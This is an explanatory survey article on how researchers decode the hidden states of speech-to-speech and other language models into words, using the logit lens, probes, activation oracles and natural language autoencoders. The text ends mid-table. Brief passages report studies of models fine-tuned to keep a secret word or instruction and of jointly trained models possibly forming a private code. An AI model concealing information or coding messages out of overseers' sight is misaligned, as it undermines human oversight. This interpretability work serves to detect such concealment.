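# Decoding the hidden states of speech-to-speech models into text

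## What happens between hearing and speaking in a speech-to-speech model?

A speech-to-speech model is a neural network that takes in speech and answers in speech. Older voice assistants did this with a cascade of three programs: a speech recogniser transcribed the user's speech, a text language model composed a reply, and a synthesiser read it aloud. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, still consider cascades a strong baseline for many tasks, but a transcript leaves out the tone of voice, and the recogniser's mistakes carry over into the reply. Cascades are also slow. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, put their typical delay at several seconds, whereas people in conversation answer one another within a few hundred milliseconds.

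A speech-to-speech model keeps sound in numerical form throughout, so it lacks the intermediate written transcript that makes a cascade easy to inspect. A developer who wants to know how the model interpreted a question has only its hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer. In 2025 and 2026, several groups converted hidden states back into words to see what a model heard, what it was about to answer, and whether it was listening or preparing to speak. How useful these words are depends on the model and the part of it they come from.

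### From sound to vectors

Suppose a caller asks a restaurant's voice assistant, "Can I have a table at nine?" The microphone produces a waveform, a series of air pressure measurements. Moshi, which Défossez and colleagues built at the French laboratory Kyutai, uses 24,000 measurements a second, so a two-second question becomes 48,000 numbers. A speech encoder, which is a separate neural network, condenses them.

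Some encoders output continuous vectors. The encoder in Qwen3-Omni, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, outputs one vector for every 80 milliseconds of sound, according to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025). Other encoders match each vector to the nearest entry in a learned codebook and keep only that entry's number. This number is an audio token, a discrete code for a short slice of sound, which a language model can read and produce much as it does text.

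Audio tokens differ in what they preserve. Phonetic tokens come from clustering the output of a model that learned the patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings. *SPIRIT-LM* (Nguyen, Muller et al., 2025) used one such model, HuBERT, to build a vocabulary of 501 tokens, and encoded speech at 25 tokens a second. Phonetic tokens track speech sounds closely but drop much of what identifies the speaker. Some papers call them "semantic" tokens, which is misleading because they represent sounds and carry little meaning.

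Codec tokens come from a neural audio codec, a compression network whose decoder must reconstruct the recording, including the voice. Codecs commonly use residual quantisation, in which the first codebook approximates a frame of sound and each later codebook approximates the error that remains. Moshi's codec, Mimi, handles 12.5 frames a second and picks one entry from each of eight codebooks for every frame, which makes 100 tokens a second. Unlike in the usual scheme, Défossez and colleagues trained one codebook separately to match the output of the speech model WavLM, so that it holds mostly linguistic content, and left the acoustic detail to the other seven.

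These choices limit the information available to later layers. For example, "nine" and "five" share a vowel, so if the encoder blurs the consonants around it, later layers cannot tell the two words apart from the sound alone.

The encoder's vectors still have to fit the backbone, the large language model at the centre of the system, which is usually trained on text first. They often have the wrong width, and there are too many of them, since a second of English speech corresponds to only three or four text tokens. A modality adapter, a small network between encoder and backbone, deals with both problems. It may be a convolution that steps over several frames at a time, or a Q-Former, in which a fixed set of trained query vectors collects information from the encoder's output. Models that use audio tokens can be simpler, because their designers can add the tokens to the backbone's vocabulary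 and train a vector for each, as if they were new words.

### Inside the backbone

The backbone is a stack of layers that receives a sequence of vectors, one per position. Each layer updates the vector at every position using information from earlier positions. The hidden state $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Moshi's main network has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. It uses one position per 80 milliseconds, so the caller's two-second question fills 25 positions and produces 800 hidden states, or more than three million numbers.

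Words come into it, in normal operation, only at the top of the stack. The vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens that the model can put out: 32,000 text tokens in Moshi's case, most of them words or pieces of words. A final projection, the unembedding matrix $W$, turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the list, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(x \mid i) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W\,\mathrm{Norm}\left(h_i^{(L)}\right)\right)_x$$

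Here $x$ is a token, $L$ is the last layer and Norm is a rescaling step. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. If the tokens are audio tokens, a codec decoder or a vocoder (a network that renders codes as sound) turns them into a waveform. Converting the hidden states of the lower layers into words is not part of this procedure and requires a separate decoding method.

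### Four designs

Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox take in speech and output text. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) describes the design that most such models share: a pretrained encoder, a modality adapter, and a text language model that receives the adapted speech alongside a written prompt. Developers often freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the adapter. A spoken reply requires a separate synthesiser. Several of the key decoding experiments used models of this type, which form only the first half of a speech-to-speech system. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about how models produce speech. Their findings about how models take in speech may well apply to models that talk, but that needs checking.

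Models trained on interleaved speech and text handle both in a single sequence. Nguyen and colleagues made SpiritLM by continuing the training of Llama 2, a text model with seven billion parameters, on text, on speech, and on sentences that switch between the two at word boundaries. In one of their examples, "the cat" and "the mat" appear as text and "sat on" appears between them as HuBERT speech tokens, with a marker at each change. The model is trained only to predict the next token, whether text or speech. An extended version adds tokens for pitch and speaking style, because HuBERT tokens convey expression badly.

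In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) examined the hidden states of several models, including SIMS, an interleaved model built on the smaller Llama 3.2. They stress that nobody trained these models to transcribe. That is true of the training objective, but preparing the data requires time-aligned transcripts to cut up the sentences. Training on sentences that switch from speech to text partway through also rewards a network for relating the two. Nguyen and colleagues chose interleaving hoping it would have this effect.

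Moshi is a full-duplex model, which means it listens and speaks at the same time, without fixed turns. Every 80 milliseconds it processes 17 tokens: eight for the user's audio, eight for its own audio and one for text. The main network reads the tokens from previous steps and predicts the text token. A smaller network then uses that text token to help predict the eight audio tokens of Moshi's voice, one after another. It can also predict the user's next audio, but in live use the system replaces those predictions with the real audio.

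Défossez and colleagues call Moshi's text stream an "inner monologue", but the name can mislead because the stream is an output. It spells out the words Moshi is speaking, in step with the voice, and in English conversation about 65% of it is padding between words. It never includes the user's words, because transcribing them in real time would have been difficult and using an outside recogniser would have defeated the purpose of the design. Earlier in training, though, a single text stream carried the words of every speaker, sometimes up to 0.6 seconds behind the audio. Moshi was therefore trained in part to transcribe speech it had already received, which may be why the user's words can be found in its hidden states, if they are found there.

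For *PersonaPlex*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2026) trained Moshi further on synthetic dialogues, many of them customer-service calls to businesses such as restaurants and banks. The resulting model takes its role from a written prompt and its voice from a short recording. The caller who wants a table might well be talking to a model like this.

Qwen3-Omni divides the work between two networks. The Thinker takes in audio and generates a text reply, and the Talker turns that reply into speech, in the form of codec tokens. In the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which introduced this design, the Talker receives both the Thinker's text and its internal representations. The Qwen3-Omni team removed the text representations because, in its view, they hold practically the same information as the text tokens. The Talker now receives the text along with audio and visual features. The team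 says one advantage is that a safety filter can change the text before the Talker voices it. The change matters for decoding because a plan that exists only in the Thinker's text states can't affect Qwen3-Omni's speech until the Thinker writes it out.

### Three texts that are easy to confuse

An outside transcript comes from a separate recogniser, often OpenAI's Whisper, that processes a recording of the conversation. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) transcribed the answers of full-duplex models this way to grade them. Such a transcript is evidence about the sound, and it mixes the recogniser's errors with the speaker's. In *Chain-of-Thought Training for Open E2E Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2025) had a conventional synthesiser read out known replies from telephone conversations.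 Whisper's transcript of the synthesised speech still had a word error rate of 8.5%, which does not separate the synthesiser's errors from Whisper's.

The model's own text stream consists of tokens that the model emitted. In Moshi and PersonaPlex, this stream contains the reply but not the user's question. Other systems output both as text. Arora, Tian and colleagues trained a model that emits a transcript of the user's words, then a text reply, and then the speech. The transcript looks like Whisper's, but the model also uses it as input for the reply.

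A decoded reading consists of the words that researchers obtain from a hidden state, whether or not the model ever outputs them. Sternberg and colleagues gave an interleaved model the spoken words "The capital of the United Kingdom is" and found "London" in its intermediate layers. They decoded the word from states that the model computed while processing the prompt, not from a text stream. A speech recogniser could not have transcribed "London" from the recording, because nobody had said it.

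### A table at nine

If a caller asks for a table at nine and the assistant answers, "Certainly, I have you down for a table at five," at least three different faults could have produced the error.

The error may be in perception. Perhaps the line was noisy and the audio tokens lost the consonants, or the tokens were adequate but the backbone still misidentified them as "five".

The error may lie in reasoning. The model heard "nine" correctly, but the restaurant's prompt lists a free table at five, and the model confirmed that table instead of explaining that nine was taken. Roy and colleagues test for something similar with a probe in which the customer reads out a Social Security number that differs by one digit from the one in the assistant's prompt, and asks whether it is correct. On questions in that slot of the test, GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave Google's Gemini 4.7, PersonaPlex 4.6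 and Moshi 1.4. The scores are good enough to rank the systems, but they do not show whether a failing model misheard the digit or heard it correctly and never compared it with the prompt.

The model may instead have composed "nine" but voiced "five", which would be a fault in generation. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes faults of this kind, including skipped words, incorrect pronunciations and ambiguous rendering of numbers, which it attributes to text and speech tokens running at different rates. The Qwen team changed how its Talker aligns the two to reduce these faults.

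If a caller says "nine" and a cascade replies "five", a developer can check the transcript in the log. A transcript that has "five" points to the recogniser, while one that has "nine" followed by a written reply with "five" points to the language model. In a speech-to-speech model, the caller's "nine" may never have become text. Some of these models do produce a text stream, but it helps locate the error only in some cases. If the text has "nine" while the voice says "five", something went wrong in generation, but if the text has "five", the error could be in either perception or reasoning.

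Even when a model writes its own transcript, the transcript does not prove what the reply was based on. In the system of Arora, Tian and colleagues, the text reply depends on the user's audio as well as the transcript, so the model could have taken "nine" from the audio even if the transcript has it right.

Errors would be easier to trace if perception, reasoning and generation were separate parts of the network. Some designs do use a separate network to generate the voice, such as the Talker in Qwen3-Omni and the smaller network that predicts audio tokens in Moshi. But Moshi's main network processes the caller's sound and chooses the assistant's next word in the same layers and at the same positions, so no boundary inside it divides perception from reasoning. Errors in perception and errors in reasoning need very different repairs. Training on noisier recordings might help a model that misheard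 the hour, but it would not help one that heard the hour correctly and confirmed the wrong table. Decoding "nine" from the positions where the caller said the word would suggest that perception was not at fault, provided that the later layers had access to that information and used it.

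## How can a hidden state be turned into words?

A Moshi hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers, with no labels showing which ones relate to a word such as "nine". Researchers turn hidden states into words by comparing them with vectors whose words are already known, training a small classifier on them, or giving them to a language model that writes a description. These methods can give different answers for the same hidden state, so a reader needs to know which one produced a decoded "nine".

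### The logit lens

The simplest method reuses the model's own output step. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020 for the text model GPT-2. One takes the hidden state at position $i$ after some layer $\ell$, applies the model's final normalisation, multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W$, and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

$$p^{(\ell)}(x \mid i) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W\,\mathrm{Norm}\left(h_i^{(\ell)}\right)\right)_x$$

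This is the formula for the model's real output, except that $\ell$ has replaced the last layer $L$.

Nobody trained $W$ on the middle layers, so it is not obvious that the result should make sense. It often does because the layers of a transformer add to a shared running sum, the residual stream. Layer $k$ computes an update $F_k$ from the state below it and adds that update to the state. The last hidden state is therefore any earlier one plus everything that later layers added:

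$$h^{(L)} = h^{(\ell)} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\left(h^{(k-1)}\right)$$

The logit lens sets the updates from all remaining layers to zero (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*). If the lower layers have added a large component in the direction of "nine", the unembedding matrix will give "nine" a high score before the later layers add their updates.

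A toy model with two-number hidden states and a four-token vocabulary can show the arithmetic. Just after somebody says "white", the state is (1, 1) after a middle layer and (2, 0) a few layers later at the same position. To score a token, we multiply each number in the state by the matching number in the token's vector and add the products. The vector for "why" is (1, 2), so its score for the first state is 1×1 + 1×2 = 3. The toy model leaves out normalisation.

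| Token | Vector | Score for (1, 1) | Probability | Score for (2, 0) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | (2, 0) | 2 | 24% | 4 | 78% |
| why | (1, 2) | 3 | 64% | 2 | 10% |
| wide | (0, 1) | 1 | 9% | 0 | 1% |
| audio unit | (1, −1) | 0 | 3% | 2 | 10% |

The layers in between added (1, −1), which moved "white" from second place to first. The 64% for "why" is the probability that the model would have output "why" if the remaining layers had added nothing, which never happens in normal use. It does not measure the model's confidence that the audio contained "why".

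Normalisation would change these percentages. If it scaled each state so that its squared numbers averaged 1, the first state would stay the same and the second would shrink to (1.41, 0). "White" would drop from 78% to about 65% but still rank first. Real models also multiply each number by a learned weight at this step, which can change the order of the candidates.

Sternberg and colleagues saw "why" turn into "white" in a real model as more of the spoken word arrived. In such a case, an early "why" reflects an unfinished word, not necessarily a recognition error.

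The interleaved models in that study score text and audio tokens together, so adding up the probabilities of all the text tokens gives the share of the distribution that falls on text. In the toy example, this share is 97% for the first state and about 90% for the second. A vocabulary with many more text tokens than audio tokens will inflate the share, so Sternberg and colleagues repeated the calculation with only the 200 top-ranked tokens. The measurement would be pointless for Moshi, because its main network scores only text tokens and a logit lens therefore returns text whatever the hidden state contains.

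The logit lens takes very little compute and needs no training or labelled recordings. For Moshi, it takes about 131 million multiplications per hidden state, and a graphics processor can handle all 800 states of a two-second question in well under a second.

This method assumes that a middle layer uses the same directions for the same words as the last layer, and it misses anything stored in other directions. It also produces one token at a time, while a long surname takes several. *AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025), a study of three audio models, notes the common practice of letting the first token stand for the whole, but other names may begin with the same token. In some scripts, even a single character can be split across tokens. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) uses the older Llama 2 for its Hindi script example because newer tokenisers split the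 characters into bytes, which leaves the decoded output in fragments.

A less obvious limitation is that a logit lens score alone doesn't show whether the model has just received a word or predicts that it will come next, because the unembedding matrix is trained to predict the next token. Someone who has the recording can usually tell which.

Some researchers consider only a few candidate words. To test whether a model's hidden states encode a speaker's gender, Yang and colleagues compare the probabilities of just the possible labels and count how often the right one is highest. This is more sensitive than requiring "female" to have the highest probability in the entire vocabulary. But a forced choice always yields an answer, and with two labels, random guessing would be right about half the time.

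### Adjusting for depth

The assumption about shared directions fails badly in some models. When Belrose and colleagues tried the logit lens on the text model BLOOM and on a small model called OPT, the lens's top candidate was often the input token in more than half of the layers. They counted this as a failure because they wanted to follow the model's prediction of the next word. The same behaviour would be useful to someone who wants to identify the words in a speech model's input.

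On GPT-Neo, a text model with 2.7 billion parameters, the logit lens gave some vocabulary items too much probability on average and others too little. This discrepancy with the model's real output was 4 or 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer before it applies the unembedding matrix:

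$$p_{\text{tuned}}^{(\ell)}(x \mid i) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W\,\mathrm{Norm}\left(A_\ell\,h_i^{(\ell)} + b_\ell\right)\right)_x$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents what later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the directions of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer. Suppose a lower layer of the toy model stores its two numbers in reverse order, so that "white" appears as (0, 2). The logit lens would decode this as "why" with 86% probability. A matrix that swaps the two numbers restores (2, 0), which is decoded as "white".

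Belrose and colleagues trained each correction to reproduce the model's own final distribution, using 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. For hidden states as wide as Moshi's, the matrix $A_\ell$ has about 17 million entries, whereas a new unembedding matrix for the same layer would have 131 million. A tuned lens trained on one model also worked nearly as well on a fine-tuned version of that model.

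The tuned lens is a poor fit for some speech models because its correction is trained only to recover what the model will finally output. In an interleaved model that answers in speech, the final output consists of audio tokens, so a tuned lens would learn to predict those tokens from the middle layers and might well suppress the text that a researcher was looking for. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested a tuned lens on models that take in images and found that it did no better than the logit lens.

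### Looking for the nearest word

The other end of the model offers a different set of reference vectors. A text model's input embedding matrix stores one vector per token, and a modality adapter has the job of producing vectors that can take their place. It is natural to ask which token an adapted piece of speech most resembles. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* answers with

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \cos\left(q - m,\; E_x - m\right)$$

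where $q$ is the adapter's output, $E_x$ is the embedding of token $x$, and $m$ is the average of all the embeddings. Subtracting $m$ removes whatever the embeddings have in common. The cosine compares directions and ignores length, which can change the ranking. If the toy vectors were input embeddings, the state (1, 1) would still be closest to "why" (without the subtraction), but "white" and "wide" would tie for second place, where the logit lens put "white" well ahead.

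The nearest token is rarely the word in the transcript, so the study classifies matches in steps. A token counts as a transcription if it equals the spoken word, and as a translation if it equals the word's translation. If neither applies, the token counts as related in meaning when a separate set of word embeddings gives a similarity of at least 0.54. If that test also fails, the word counts as matched by sound when at least half of its speech sounds appear, in order, in the aligned tokens.

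For the French sentence "il est mort à Osaka mardi" (he died in Osaka on Tuesday), the method finds "died" for "mort". For "mardi" it finds "Sunday", which is the wrong day but counts as related in meaning, with a similarity of 0.74. Even with these generous rules, the method accounts for at most half of the words, depending on the model and the language.

Comparing speech vectors with token embeddings requires only the embedding matrix, plus alignments and translations to grade the results. But it assumes that a speech vector should resemble a single token out of context. Qwen2-Audio's adapter produces a vector for every 40 milliseconds of audio, which is shorter than most speech sounds, so there may be no single token for a vector to resemble.

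Krojer and colleagues drop this assumption. They observe that the logit lens and nearest-embedding search both score the hidden state against a fixed list of reference vectors and return the labels of the best matches. Their latent lens does the same with a different list. It runs a large collection of sentences through the backbone and stores the hidden states of the words in context, at several layers. For a hidden state from an image, it then returns the words whose stored states have the highest cosine similarity to it, along with the sentences they came from.

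In tests on 15 models that take in images, GPT-5 judged whether any of the five best candidates fitted the relevant part of the image. It accepted 68% of hidden states with the latent lens, 32% with nearest-embedding search and 24% with the logit lens. The judging was lenient, since a candidate could pass by naming something elsewhere in the picture. This applied to all three methods, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. The logit lens did worse, for example, on a picture of written text. It returned plausible next words, such as "potato", while the latent lens returned "couch", which was in the text.

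Matching hidden states against a stored collection requires storage and preparation. Krojer and colleagues encoded about three million captions for each backbone, which took 13 hours in all and filled 26 gigabytes. A much smaller collection would have been enough, since using 1% of the stored states lowered the share of interpretable hidden states only from 72% to 67%. The method also can't find a word that never occurs in the captions, because that word has no stored state to match.

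Sternberg and colleagues adapted the latent lens to speech in a simpler form. They averaged all the occurrences of a word at a given layer into one vector, which merges the word's different senses. Their candidate list consisted of the words under test and random distractors, so it always contained the right answer, which makes the task easier than open-ended decoding. Krojer and colleagues also found that image states entering the backbone tend to resemble text states from its middle layers, around layers 8 to 16. If speech behaves similarly, a search confined to the same layer will miss some early matches.

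### Linear probes

All of the reference vectors so far come from the model itself. A linear probe learns its own from labelled examples. It is a classifier with one weight vector per label:

$$p_{\text{probe}}^{(\ell)}(y \mid i) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U_\ell\,h_i^{(\ell)} + c_\ell\right)_y$$

The model stays frozen while training adjusts $U_\ell$ and $c_\ell$. Sternberg and colleagues trained their probes on five million positions of transcribed speech, with the 10,000 most frequent tokens and the test words as labels. For each layer, they trained one probe for the current word and another for the next. On states as wide as Moshi's, a probe of this size would have about 41 million weights per layer. The method assumes that a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state is enough to identify the label. It can find only what its designers included among the labels.

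A character probe is a linear probe whose labels are letters. One classifier predicts the first letter of the spoken word, another the second, and so on. Because it predicts letters rather than whole words, it could in principle recover a surname that appears in no word list. However, it needs the spelling of every training word, and English spelling corresponds only loosely to sound. If a probe outputs "nite" for "night", the hidden state might encode only speech sounds, which the probe itself converts into letters.

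If a probe has enough training data, its accuracy may come from what the probe has learned rather than from what the hidden state represents. Suppose a probe classifies spoken words as numbers or other words and is right 95% of the time. The hidden state may represent "nine" as a number and "table" as another kind of word. Or it may hold only the identity of each word, and the probe may have memorised which ones are numbers.

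John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to tell these cases apart. A control task randomly assigns every word to one of two groups and keeps the assignment fixed. For example, "nine" and "table" might go in group A and "five" in group B. An identical probe is then trained to predict the groups. There is no reason for a model to represent such a grouping, so a probe that predicts it correctly for new recordings must have memorised the list. The gap between the probes' accuracies on the real and control tasks is called selectivity. If the control probe scores 60%, the 95% for numbers reflects something about the model, whereas if it scores 93%, the result mostly reflects the probe's ability to memorise.

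Control tasks are less useful when the label is the word itself, because giving each word a random new name leaves the problem exactly as hard as before. Such a probe may be reading something like the written word from the hidden state, or only sounds that it has learned to recognise from its millions of transcribed examples. Comparing the same probe across different states helps distinguish these. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* trains probes on the speech encoder's output and on the adapter's output, so the difference between their results reflects what the adapter adds or loses.

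Sternberg and colleagues also compared each spoken word with 20 others of similar frequency. This check rules out a method scoring well by always guessing common words, but it does not measure how much recognition the probe itself has learned to do. They trained comparison models without interleaved data, but applied only the logit lens to them. Their logit lens results are therefore stronger evidence of text inside the model than their probes' higher scores.

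The comparison uses Recall@k, the share of spoken words that a method ranks among its top $k$ candidates. A word counts as found if it is among those candidates at any of its audio positions and at any layer up to a given depth. Each method therefore has many chances to match each word, which makes accidental matches more likely.

### Two lenses on one hidden state

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, showed how far two methods can diverge. They studied Huginn, a text model that passes its hidden states through the same four blocks of layers again and again before two final blocks, the coda, prepare the output. They gave it small sums such as (9 + 8) × 2 and decoded the state after every block in two ways. One was the logit lens. The other, the coda lens, sends the hidden state through the coda before unembedding it:

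$$p_{\text{coda}}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W\,\mathrm{Norm}\left(C\left(\mathrm{Norm}(s)\right)\right)\right)_x$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state and $C$ stands for the two coda blocks.

In one example, the logit lens turned the state after the fourth block into "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne" and "impulse", while the coda lens turned the same state into "6", "5", "1", "7" and "2". The reverse happened after the first block, where the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave "answer", "answers", "tru", "clarification" and "spa". The pattern held across 100 sums. After the fourth block, nearly all of the coda lens's top candidates were numbers, compared with almost none of the logit lens's.

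Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth block stores its results in a different form because both the first block of the next round and the coda have to use them. A researcher with only the logit lens would have concluded that the block erases the arithmetic, so gibberish from one lens is weak evidence that a hidden state lacks the information.

The digits from the coda lens are also uncertain evidence, because the coda may have computed some of them itself. It consists of two full transformer blocks, which can combine information from other positions and do further computation. Ordinary backbones do not reuse their layers, so the jumps between neighbouring layers are probably smaller in most speech models. But an interleaved model also has to turn text-like states back into audio tokens near the top, and a lens that works well in its middle layers may fail there.

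### Descriptions in sentences

Some newer methods use a language model to describe the hidden state in sentences, which can express things a list of tokens can't, such as that a caller is asking for a table and sounds impatient. In Patchscopes, one of the earliest, the researcher saves a hidden state from the model under study, then runs a language model on a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and inserts the saved vector into that run. The model's continuation of the prompt serves as the description. If the describing model is a copy of the model under study, no training is necessary. LatentQA fine-tunes the describing model to answer questions about hidden states, such as what tone an assistant has been told to adopt.

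Unlike a list of tokens, a fluent description may come from the describing model's own knowledge rather than from the hidden states. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, starting with a benchmark of facts, such as the currency of a given country. A describing model trained on LatentQA data answered 64% of the questions correctly from the hidden states of Llama 3.1, and Patchscopes answered 38%. The same Llama model also answered 64% correctly when given the original text and no hidden states. High scores on this benchmark therefore do not prove that a method reveals anything beyond the input.

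Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states. Answers based on these reconstructions were about as accurate as LatentQA's on most categories. So a describing model could do well by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

In their last set of tests, Li and colleagues separated what the model under study knew from what the describing model knew. They invented people, gave them a home country, a favourite food and other traits, and fine-tuned the model under study on their biographies. When the traits fitted the names, the LatentQA method named the right country 72% of the time. The describing model had never seen the biographies, but a name often suggests a country. When the traits were shuffled among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. When the traits themselves were also invented, accuracy was zero in every category.

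The score of zero is harsh, because the test required the describing model to spell made-up words it had never seen. The shuffled version is fairer because it uses ordinary words, but the method failed that too. In the reverse experiment, only the describing model had learned the invented facts. It produced the "right" answers in 12% to 45% of cases when given states from a model that had learned none of them. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since each trait had at most ten possible values. But the model under study had not learned the list of values, so the words must have come from the describing model.

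Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, supply what amounts to a reply. They trained describing models on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and the task of predicting the words just before or after a stretch of hidden states. To insert a vector $v$ at a placeholder in the question, they scale it to the length of the state $h$ already there and add it:

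$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Training took 10 GPU hours for a model with eight billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

Karvonen and colleagues tested these oracles on twenty versions of Google's Gemma 2, each trained to hint at a particular word without ever saying it. The word did not appear in the prompt, and the oracle, which they had trained on the unmodified Gemma, had no other access to it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. Recovering the input text can't explain this result, so some of the information must have come from the hidden states. On a second task, the oracle found a secret instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind, but there the prompt contained the instruction in encoded form.

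A description can draw on the hidden state or on the describing model's own knowledge, and a single description is not enough to tell which. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) acknowledges that oracles remain hard to evaluate because they may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. It criticises two parts of the standard training, the LatentQA conversations and the prediction of neighbouring words. Its proposed changes include better conversations and the use of vectors from several layers and positions at once.

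### Can reconstruction keep a description honest?

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, took another approach at the AI company Anthropic. They train two language models together. The verbaliser turns a hidden state into a description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) writes the goal as

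$$\max_{V,\,R}\; \cos\left(R(V(h)),\, h\right)$$

with $V$ for the verbaliser and $R$ for the reconstructor. The method needs no labelled questions. A vague guess should also earn a poor score, because the reconstructor can't rebuild a particular state from a sentence that would fit thousands of them. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved.

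A description can be good enough to rebuild a hidden state without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score rewards descriptions for identifying a hidden state, much as a shelf mark identifies a library book without describing its contents. Two models trained together could develop a private code in which a sentence about dogs stands for a baking recipe. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives this example but does not call such a description false, because nobody can rule out that it captures something about the computation. This caution is fair, but it leaves the user with a description that nobody can check.

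The score also applies to a description as a whole, so if nine claims are enough to rebuild the state, a tenth can be wrong and barely lower the score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* therefore examines individual claims. It also notes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warned that the training goal does not force descriptions to be faithful.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted hidden states, as in the analogy "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions mostly named the expected result and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. A describing model that ignored the resulting vector could not have done this. The autoencoders also worked without retraining on lightly fine-tuned versions of their models, though reconstruction became noticeably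 worse for the largest model.

Researchers have begun to add control comparisons to their tests. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether an essay writer's native language can be identified. It prompts Qwen3-8B, the model under study, with 32 wordings of the question, once with the essay and once with descriptions of several of the model's hidden states for that essay. The descriptions would have to lead to better answers than the essay does to suggest that they contain information missing from the model's answers about the essay. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) decodes hidden states into phrases of several tokens. To check the results, it swaps in a different hidden state and ranks the same list of candidate phrases again. If the ranking does not change, it did not depend on the hidden state.

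All of these tests used text models. Yang and colleagues ran the Patchscopes software on audio models, but only to compute the logit lens, so they did not test whole-sentence descriptions of speech.

The objection that a description merely recovers the input is weaker for speech, because someone who wants to know whether a model heard "nine" needs the input recovered correctly. But the describing model's own knowledge could still hide the fault a developer is looking for. Suppose noise has wiped out the hour in "Can I have a table at nine?" A language model may still write that the caller wants a table at nine, because it has learned that people often book tables for then. A developer could test for such a guess by replacing the hidden states with those from a clear recording of "five". If the description still gave nine o'clock, that would expose the guess.

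## Can decoding show which words the model heard?

If a speech model turns the caller's "nine" into something like the written word, decoding should find that word at the positions where the caller said it. Sternberg and colleagues recovered most spoken words this way from interleaved models, although the training objective didn't require a transcript. They call this implicit transcription, but the number of words they recovered depends heavily on the decoding method. In other speech models, decoding can fail to show a word the model recognised, or can show the correct word before the model writes a different one.

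### Text in the middle layers

Sternberg and colleagues wrote 282 short, unfinished prompts, such as "The color of grass is" and "One plus one equals", and turned them into speech with a small synthesiser, Kokoro-82M. They then used Whisper to locate the start and end of every word, which let them assign each audio position to a known word. The test is easy because the synthetic voice is clear and because stock phrases such as "the capital of" recur often, so a model can score well with a small vocabulary.

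Before looking for particular words, one study measured how the logit lens divides its probability between text tokens and audio tokens. In SIMS-Llama, which has 28 layers, audio tokens dominate up to about layer 2 and text tokens dominate from there to layer 25. Audio tokens dominate again in layers 26 to 28, where the model has to predict the next slice of sound. When the same sentences entered the model as text, text tokens dominated in every layer.

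Speech therefore seems to pass through a text-like stage before it becomes speech again. But the curve follows the most text-like position in each word rather than the average, and it doesn't show whether the text matches the recording. How often the spoken word appears among the candidates is more informative. Using the logit lens, Sternberg and colleagues found 61.9% of the spoken words among SIMS-Llama's ten highest-ranked candidates (Recall@10). The share was 37.2% for the top candidate alone and 73.8% for the top 30. An earlier version of the paper's abstract gave 77%, roughly SIMS-Llama's result with 50 candidates.

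In a model with 28 layers, a word that covers ten audio positions can appear in any of 280 candidate lists. Even so, tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary almost never appeared in any of them. But most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so the comparison with words of similar frequency is stricter.

### How the method changes the result

In an interleaved model built on Qwen2.5, the share of spoken words that can be recovered depends heavily on the decoding method. On the synthesised prompts, the logit lens found 32.9% of the words, the latent lens 58.7% and a linear probe 87.1%. Someone using only the logit lens might conclude that two thirds of the words were never represented as text inside the model.

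The probe may identify more words than the logit lens because it detects written words that the lens misses, or only because it has learned to recognise the words' sounds. In both cases, the hidden states contain enough information to tell the words apart.

Sternberg and colleagues also tested 2,100 recordings of natural speech from seven collections. For SIMS-Llama, the table gives the share of spoken words that were among the ten best candidates and, in brackets, the share for other words of similar frequency.

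| Recordings | Latent lens | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised prompts | 68.1% (14.8%) | 87.7% (9.3%) |
| VCTK, short sentences read aloud | 76.3% (10.6%) | 97.4% (9.7%) |
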